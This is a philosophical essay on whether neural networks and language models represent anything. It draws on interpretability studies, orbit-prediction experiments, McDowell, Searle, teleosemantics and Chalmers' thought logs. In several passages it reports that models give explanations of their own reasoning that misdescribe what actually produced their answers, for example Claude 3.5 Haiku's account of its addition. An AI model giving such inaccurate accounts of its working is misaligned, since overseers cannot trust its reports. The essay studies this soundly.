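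Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. The program must register its choice somewhere, but Smith argues that the reasons for the choice may not be explicit in anything less than the whole system.

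AlphaZero's search explicitly records the moves it has considered and how promising they looked, so it does use representations. The example shows that a system can choose well for reasons that none of its representations express. The search is an ordinary program outside AlphaZero's neural network, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a full search of this kind inside a language model's weights. He offers the example as proof that such competence is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is in networks.

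In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been bolder and that a better title would have said the hypothesis was wrong. He now thought that any version in which each feature has its own meaning had probably always failed because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model, but not for finding its true variables.

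His later conclusion is stronger than the regress argument supports. Someone could accept that a network must respond to some features without relying on others, and still hold that everything it operates on has a feature and only the operations lack one.

### Tacit competence or unreadable features

One reader of Smith's essay replied that researchers could not yet tell whether a network lacked a feature or had one that people could not interpret. In either case, a search for meaningful directions would find nothing. He had also tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Steering worked poorly for many concepts, which he took as weak evidence that the models had no direction for them, but the researchers may have picked the wrong directions.

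Another reader gave a reason to expect directions. If a network has to combine several pieces of information freely, it helps to keep them in separate parts of the space. If it also has to make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, some direction will lead straight across the boundary between yes and no. Smith agreed that there are theoretical arguments of this kind but thought the question was ultimately empirical.

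When asked what could count against the strong hypothesis, Smith suggested looking for a structure that clearly had a function in the network but did not fit the model of separate directions. He mentioned a study that had already found features needing more than one dimension. In that study, language models arranged the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction. But a position on a circle can still be a vehicle that the network reads, so the days of the week may be as explicit as the Othello board.

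Another suggestion was to define "feature" without relying on what people can interpret. Interventions could help, because an experimenter can copy activity from one run to another without knowing what it means. Suppose a network defends in one chess position and attacks in another. If a small part of its activity carries the reason for defending, copying that part into the second run should make the network defend there too, and should also change whatever else depends on the same reason. If the competence is tacit, no small part of the activity should have all these effects. The experimenter would have to intervene well before the network selects a move, since copying the final choice would always work. She could never be sure she had tried every part, so failing to find a vehicle would be weaker evidence than finding one.

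### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, they built a partial substitute for the model out of features and followed each feature's effects on the others. The model computed the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave something around 92. The other computed the last digit exactly, using a feature active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, include only one that ends in 5, so together the two paths gave 95.

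When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described using the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They had found no such step in its processing.

The model's description states the rule for carrying explicitly, but the model did not use that rule to produce the sum. It is like the cyclist who reads in a book how she keeps her balance. It presumably learned the explanation from texts that explain addition, and separately learned to add by getting better at predicting answers. A model's statements are therefore a poor guide to what it represents while it works.

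Lindsey and colleagues compared the last-digit features to a lookup table, though they are only partly like a calculator's table. The model's activity represents that the numbers end in 6 and 9, and then that the sum ends in 5. The fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5 is built into the weights, and no part of the model reads it as a calculator reads an entry in its table. In Dennett's terms, the digits are explicit, while the way the model gets from 6 and 9 to 5 is closer to tacit.

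The substitute only approximates the real model, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But when they changed some of the features, the model's answers changed in ways that fitted their account.

### One picture from two networks

The same last-digit feature was active outside sums, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal article from its volume number. This suggests that the model reuses one mechanism for different purposes. By contrast, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split what should be one mechanism into several that do the same job in different contexts, and to tangle together mechanisms that should be separate.

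Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point as input and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The researchers trained the second, in the usual way, to copy the first one's picture.

The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. Because the input is a position, each unit's activity over all inputs also forms a picture. In the network from Picbreeder, the left and right halves of these unit pictures match from an early layer onwards, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the two halves do not match until the final output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made the skull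 wink, whereas changing a weight in the copy only distorted the picture.

Like the three calculators, this example shows that we cannot infer how a network is organised from its behaviour, even when that behaviour is perfect. It is less clear how far this example applies to large models. The copy only had to reproduce one picture, so nothing in its training favoured handling the two sides of the skull together. A language model has to deal with far more cases than it could store separately, so its training more strongly favours reusing what it has learned.

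Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from GPT-3, a model from 2020. When asked how many things someone with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered ten in all three. They infer that it used different mechanisms for adding stationery and adding birds. But a single mechanism sensitive to irrelevant words could make the same mistake. Determining which explanation is right would require an intervention, such as damaging the model's ability to add pencils and then testing it on chickens.

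### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits provide another test of whether a network has learned one general rule. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions to see whether it would also get from the orbits to the force. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) above 0.9999.

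They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After more training on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and all of them were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

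The strange formulas are not good evidence that the network contains those laws, because the program has to return some formula even if the predictions follow no simple rule. The experiment shows that the network could not readily use what it had learned about orbits to work out forces. But Kepler's success shows that predicting orbits does not require forces, so the network might explicitly represent something else.

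Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first noticed that the network of Vafa and colleagues represented space poorly. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Linear probes could recover the coordinates from its token vectors only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86, and distances are hard to work out without accurate positions.

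Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random errors during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate small mistakes in their own predictions. They also varied how many past positions a network received. Then they used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and for the measurements that define its ellipse. The table gives the approximate R² of these probes.

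| Past positions the network could see | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. One that sees only two has too little of the curve to do this easily, but two positions are enough for Newton's method. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

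and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. The networks that saw more positions made better predictions, because fitting a long curve is less sensitive to errors. Accuracy was therefore no guide to whether a network had found Newton's law.

The probes do not show whether even the network with two positions uses force. The acceleration is almost exactly proportional to the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one, as the equation above shows. A linear probe could therefore recover its component along each axis from any activity that carried those three positions, however the network made its prediction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also found the overall size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of the positions. A conclusive test would be to increase the force represented in the network's activity, leave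 the positions unchanged, and see whether the planet's predicted path bent more sharply towards the sun.

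## Whether artificial systems have genuine content

If someone ran that test and the planet's predicted path bent as it should, this would show that the network contains a vehicle for the force and uses it. McDowell could accept this and still say that the network represents the force only "as if", because he says the same of the human visual system, which would pass similar tests.

The question is easier to discuss with a state that concerns something ordinary, such as the direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activity that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) adds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that pictures of the bridge also activate it, and that other bridges sometimes do. Suppose a tourist shows the model a photograph of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon, this "bridge state" becomes active, and the model identifies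 the place as San Francisco. Suppose also that the state passes all of Harding's tests. Is the state literally wrong about the photograph, or do we only talk as if it were?

### McDowell's case against

McDowell's 1994 paper mentions calculators but not neural networks. Applied to the bridge state, his argument would run like this:

1. The network responds only to the structure of its inputs, so it is a syntactic engine.
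2. Only a creature that lives competently in an environment literally has content.
3. The network is not such a creature.
4. So the bridge state has only as-if content, however many tests it passes.

McDowell takes the same view of the machinery inside people. He repeats a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser accused a colleague of believing that human intelligence is artificial intelligence. McDowell finds the accusation almost right, because he thinks people are genuinely intelligent but the machinery inside them only imitates intelligence.

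A frog also responds only to physical structure, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about living in an environment. For McDowell, the bridge state would lack literal content even in a machine that met this standard, because content belongs to the whole creature and never to its parts. Whether a whole machine could have content remains open.

### Original and borrowed meaning

The ink on a map has content only because people make and read maps. The philosopher John Searle contrasted this borrowed meaning with the original meaning of thoughts, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following English instructions for matching symbols. His answers look like a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding,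 and that a computer's symbols get their meaning from the people who program and use it. He thought that brains produce original meaning through their biological powers, and McDowell denies that brains have it at all, but both would say that the bridge state has none.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set Searle's example aside because it concerns understanding, which he left unexplained. They start instead from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's puzzle about whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other entries, not to actual dogs or bridges. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

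Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the content of people's own thoughts often depends on other people. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people who have heard of it can think about it, and their thoughts are about uranium no matter who interprets them. A model that learns from what people write could get its content in the same way. That content would come from people but, unlike the map's, would not depend on an interpreter.

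One weakness of this comparison is that someone who hears about uranium has already seen and handled other metals, while a model trained on text has had no such contact with anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory data alone would not supply the missing contact. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearer senses and does. A network trained to continue such recordings would connect the word "bridge" with how bridges look and how it feels to cross one, but it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with bridges. The example shows that recordings are not a substitute for contact, which makes the difference between the model and the person who hears about uranium look larger.

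A model's words might refer to things even if nothing inside the model has content. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes theories on which a name refers to something through a chain of uses going back to when someone first gave it that name. If these theories are right, "Golden Gate Bridge" can refer to the bridge in a model's answer, as it does on a postcard. Emma Borg defends a view of this kind. New names are a problem for it, because a model can make a picture out of text characters and name part of the picture, and no earlier use connects that name to that part.

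### Function and history

Defenders of teleosemantics want to explain original content without mentioning interpreters or understanding. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea all appeal to what a state is for, but they differ on what gives a state its function.

For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and learning can give the state that function. Training strengthened the bridge state's effects on the model's output because the state indicated that the bridge was the topic. The Lisbon photograph also activates the state, but the state's function is to indicate that the bridge is the topic, so it misrepresents the photograph.

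On Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends on whatever uses it. A bee's dance sends other bees in a certain direction, and this has helped bees survive because there was usually nectar there. The dance therefore means that there is nectar in that direction. The later layers of the network use the bridge state by turning it into words, so its content would be whatever had to be true for those words to succeed during training.

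On Shea's theory, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state has content only if its relation to the world helps explain how the system reliably performs a task, and evolution or learning has shaped that performance. The relation can be a correlation or a match in structure. Suppose the distances between a model's vectors for cities matched the distances on the ground. The vectors could represent where the cities are if the model relied on this match to estimate the lengths of journeys. The match alone would not be enough, because such matches are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what it would take for models trained on text to have content in this way.

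These theories explain error without appealing to an interpreter, and they apply to brains and machines alike. Someone who holds that a state of the frog's visual system literally represents a bug because of that state's history can't deny content to the bridge state just because it is in a computer.

Their appeal to history has the odd consequence, however, that two identical networks can differ in content. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the same weights as the trained model. This random network would give the same answers and make the same mistake about Lisbon, but its bridge state would have no history and therefore no content. Defenders usually accept this, and point out that a heart-shaped lump that formed by chance would not have the function of pumping blood. But if the random network can make the mistake without content, content is not needed to explain how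 the trained network makes it. At most, content helps to explain why the trained network has a bridge state at all.

### Whether text can tie a state to the world

On any of these theories, what training rewarded matters. A language model's first round of training rewards predicting the text of a novel that puts the Golden Gate Bridge in Chicago just as much as predicting the text of a guidebook. The bridge state's function at this stage therefore seems to concern texts about the bridge and not the bridge itself. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin for the view that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of task to give states a function that concerns the world.

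Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training can supply this function. People rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, partly by whether they are true. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the model. An answer that puts the bridge in San Francisco now does better than one that puts it in Chicago, because the bridge is in San Francisco. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its function concerns the world. The model need not be right very often, just as prey animals' alarms are about predators even though many are false.

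One objection is that people reward answers they believe, so a convincing falsehood earns as much reward as a truth. But people's beliefs about famous bridges are mostly true, and the truth helps explain which answers they prefer. A more serious difficulty is that the bridge state probably formed while the model was learning to predict text. For the argument to apply to this state, later training must have preserved it because it improved accuracy, not merely left it unchanged. Researchers could look for evidence of this by removing the state before the later training and checking whether the model earned lower rewards.

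In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough to give a network's states content. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it tracks the board, so training can select states for tracking it. This would give the Othello network's states content about the positions of discs. They also suggest that a model's content might not match human concepts. The bridge state may be for tracking something with no English name, such as whatever large red suspension bridges have in common in the training data. Its response to Lisbon's bridge might then be correct, even though the model's answer to the tourist was false.

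A reader of the post objected that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple controller, such as a car's cruise control, because those states guide successful behaviour. A defender of teleosemantics could accept that the cruise control represents the car's speed in a very simple way. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a connection to the things themselves is what matters, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

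### More than a link in a chain

The philosopher William Ramsey objected in 2017 that researchers call almost any state between a network's input and its output a representation. By that standard, the wire between a doorbell's button and its chime would count as a representation of visitors. Ramsey thinks a representation must do more than link a cause to an effect, such as standing in for a thing so that the system can deal with that thing when it is absent.

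In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman tries to meet this demand with four conditions that are together enough for representation:

- The state carries information about some feature.
- The system is able to use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave in ways that suit the feature, even when circumstances vary somewhat.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

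A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to find her way, but not when she uses it to soak up spilled milk. If the bridge state only made the model repeat the word "bridge" after reading it, the state would have little more claim to genuine content than the doorbell's wire. Its claim is stronger if the model uses the state to caption photographs, translate guidebooks and plan routes.

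Yetman's main opponents think that language models work like enormous lookup tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12, so researchers can test this idea with cases that no table would contain. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, then tested it on codes from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space, so that every pairing was new but the distances between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it scored only 13%. The model was very unlikely to have seen the rotated pairings before, so it probably used the relations between colours.

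Yetman does not think behaviour alone can prove this. A driver who reaches her children's school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, or she may have tried every road until she found it. Researchers therefore also have to intervene on the model's internal states. Even then, Yetman leaves open whether those states represent the world or only features of text. McDowell could accept all four conditions as a good account of when as-if content is useful.

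### Whether good prediction is enough

Interpretationists think the debate about inner states is largely irrelevant, because a system has beliefs if ascribing beliefs is the best way to explain and predict what it does. Dennett treated the chess program in much this way. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, begin with the fact that people say a chatbot has answered their question. People are generally reliable about whether someone has answered them, and answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, so users have good reason to ascribe these to the chatbot. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald use interpretation to explain how a model can introduce a new name. On their account, a model intends to name part of a drawing if ascribing that intention best explains what it writes.

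On this view, the model believes that the tourist's photograph shows San Francisco if that belief best explains its answers, including its advice on where to stay nearby. This holds whether or not the model has a bridge state. Ryder describes a "thin" notion of representation, which requires an identifiable inner state that makes the ascription true. The model could have beliefs without having representations in that sense.

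Interpretationism fits everyday life well, since people ascribed beliefs to one another long before they knew anything about brains. But the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation in a giant table. We could predict its replies by ascribing beliefs to it, yet it only looks up each reply in the table. Language models are not such machines, because they produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. Block's example still suggests that a system may not have beliefs even if ascribing them to it predicts its behavior well.

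McDowell agrees with the interpretationists that having content does not consist in having inner vehicles, but he objects to treating content as a matter of interpretation. Dennett wrote that the brain's skill with structure permits us to be interpreted as semantic engines, and McDowell replies that it enables us to be semantic engines.

### Reading a network's beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants to interpret a system using its inner workings as well as its behaviour. In the 1970s, Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour, and the philosopher David Lewis asked how to work them out from all the physical facts about the person. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network. Chalmers proposes that they build a "thought log", a running list of what a system judges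 to be true and what it aims at. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

An entry in such a log needs more than the bridge state, which represents a thing but no claim about it. If a model's states for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete thought can play different roles, since a system could believe that a war has started or have a war as its goal.

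Researchers have made some progress in reading complete thoughts from a model's activity. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover that Greg lives in Italy. Beliefs have proved harder to read. Millière and Buckner report that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect which statements a model represented as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements, so they had probably learned to detect something merely correlated with truth. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a chatbot's dispositions to act as well as its internal representations. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representations is strong but leave open whether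 these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

A complete log of a machine's inner states would not settle whether their content was literal. Chalmers avoids that question by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. McDowell could accept every entry in the log but regard the content as only "as if" content. Chalmers thinks that disputes about what really counts as belief are at least partly verbal. This dispute is not entirely verbal, because McDowell's standard concerns how the whole machine interacts with its surroundings, which the log might not show.

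### Machines and their surroundings

An image classifier that labels photographs of cats does badly by this standard. Its training may have given its states the function of indicating cats, so a defender of teleosemantics can say that it literally represents them. But it does nothing with its labels, and cats don't affect what it does next. For McDowell, it would be like a frog's eye removed from the frog and kept working on a laboratory bench.

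A language model that takes in pictures can also tell the tourist about the bridge in his photograph, respond when he says he took it in Lisbon, and correct itself. If a conversation counts as an environment, the model is fairly competent in it. But that environment consists of words and images, so this competence does not clearly show that the model has information about bridges, rather than only about words and images of them.

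Robots have surroundings in a more ordinary sense. Spitzer describes the mobile robots that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, called "creatures". Earlier robots built a model of their surroundings, and a central processor decided how to act on it. Brooks gave his robots several layers of control that each responded to the world independently, and they coped much better with surroundings that nobody had arranged for them. Their lack of a central representation would not count against them by McDowell's standard, which requires only that a creature have machinery complex enough to make its competence intelligible.

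Google DeepMind announced a much more capable system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial in which it controlled a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car required. It corrected gaps on its own and succeeded 96% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* explains that one model plans from instructions and camera video, and another issues the movement commands. The system's training combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials and touch data from 5,000 hours of handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

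Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot's body would not by itself give the model new content. They think systems like Gemini Robotics are different because training preserves some of their states because those states help them choose actions that change the world in the right way. If a glint of light made the robot Apollo reach into an empty corner of a bin, they could say that one of its states literally misrepresented a bracket as being there.

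McDowell would ask about the whole robot, and his two questions about frogs are easy to adapt. The first is what a machine would need to be informed of to fill trays this well, which includes at least where the brackets are and which places in the tray are empty. The second is whether we can understand how its equipment could make this possible. Cameras and a trained network seem to explain it at least as well as a frog's eye explains how the frog finds specks.

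It is less clear what corresponds to the frog. Gemini Robotics runs on cloud servers, so much of the machinery is outside the robot, and the same model can control quite different bodies. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar question about software agents that combine a language model with memory and tools. The content could belong to the model, to the whole temporary assembly, or to a process that lasts over time. In the factory, we could count the robot, the servers and their connection as one system while they work together, whereas a frog remains the same animal from one task to the next.

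Searle argued that the man in the Chinese room would still only be matching symbols even if some of the symbols he received came from a camera and some of those he sent out moved a robot's arms. But McDowell can't use this argument against robots, because the man corresponds to the robot's brain. McDowell thinks that our own brains understand nothing either, so the man's ignorance would not show that the robot was uninformed.

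### Whether needs are essential

A robot may cope with bins and trays without living among them. A frog that misses too many bugs starves, so its mistakes are bad for the frog. If the robot Apollo fills a tray wrongly, the mistake is bad for Mercedes-Benz rather than for Apollo. Apollo's purposes seem to come from people, just as a map's meaning does. McDowell speaks of an animal's "needs or goals", but doesn't say whether a creature could have goals without needs.

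Purposes that come from others can become an animal's own. Breeders and shepherds gave the sheepdog its aim of gathering sheep, but it sees the sheep just as well. An animal also doesn't have to need the particular thing it sees. A frog whose keepers feed it through a tube no longer needs to catch bugs, but it can still see them. These animals have other needs, however, so the examples don't show that something with no needs at all could have content.

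Engineers can also give a machine something like a need. A robotic vacuum cleaner returns to its charger before its battery runs out, and it needs the charger if a need is just what a thing requires to keep working. But perhaps something is a real need only if going without it is bad for the thing itself. This doesn't have to involve feeling, since drought is bad for a tree, which presumably feels nothing. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, the tree grows and repairs itself using what it takes in. This may be part of being alive, but it is hard to see why a creature would have to repair itself to be wrong about where a bug is.

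The better reason to doubt that Apollo has genuine content is that it had only one job, in a place people had arranged for it. A frog uses what it sees to feed, escape from predators and find its way back to the water, and these aims can conflict. The difference is one of degree, and it is already shrinking. DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks.

Whether Apollo is conscious is a different question. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without being conscious or even having a mind. Chalmers expects consciousness to be harder to identify in a network than beliefs and goals, because the gap between computational facts and facts about experience is wider. Someone could hold that Apollo is informed about brackets but feels nothing, and evidence that it is informed would not show that it feels anything.

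### Frogs and reasons

If Apollo is informed about brackets, it may be informed only in the way a frog is informed about specks. McDowell ties concepts to the ability to step back and ask whether things are as they seem, and frogs lack this ability. So a robot could have the kind of content a frog has without having concepts.

A language model trained only on text can discuss whether a bridge in a photograph someone describes might be in Lisbon, weigh the evidence and change its answer, but it has never seen a bridge. If thoughts are about the world only if they are answerable to it through experience, as McDowell argues in *Mind and World*, the model's skill with words does not give it thoughts about bridges.

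Gemini Robotics combines language with cameras, so it might seem to have what each of the other systems lacks. Suppose the robot Apollo left a place in a tray empty and explained that the bracket was bent. The explanation might not describe why it did so, even though it would look like a reason. Chalmers points out that when models write out their reasoning, it often misdescribes what led to their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. An engineer could test Apollo's explanation by changing its record of the bracket from bent to straight, and seeing whether it both put the bracket in the tray and stopped giving the explanation. If so, the explanation would at least depend on the same state as the action. For McDowell, the robot would also have to be able to ask whether what it saw was a good enough reason to leave the place empty, and to act on the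 answer.
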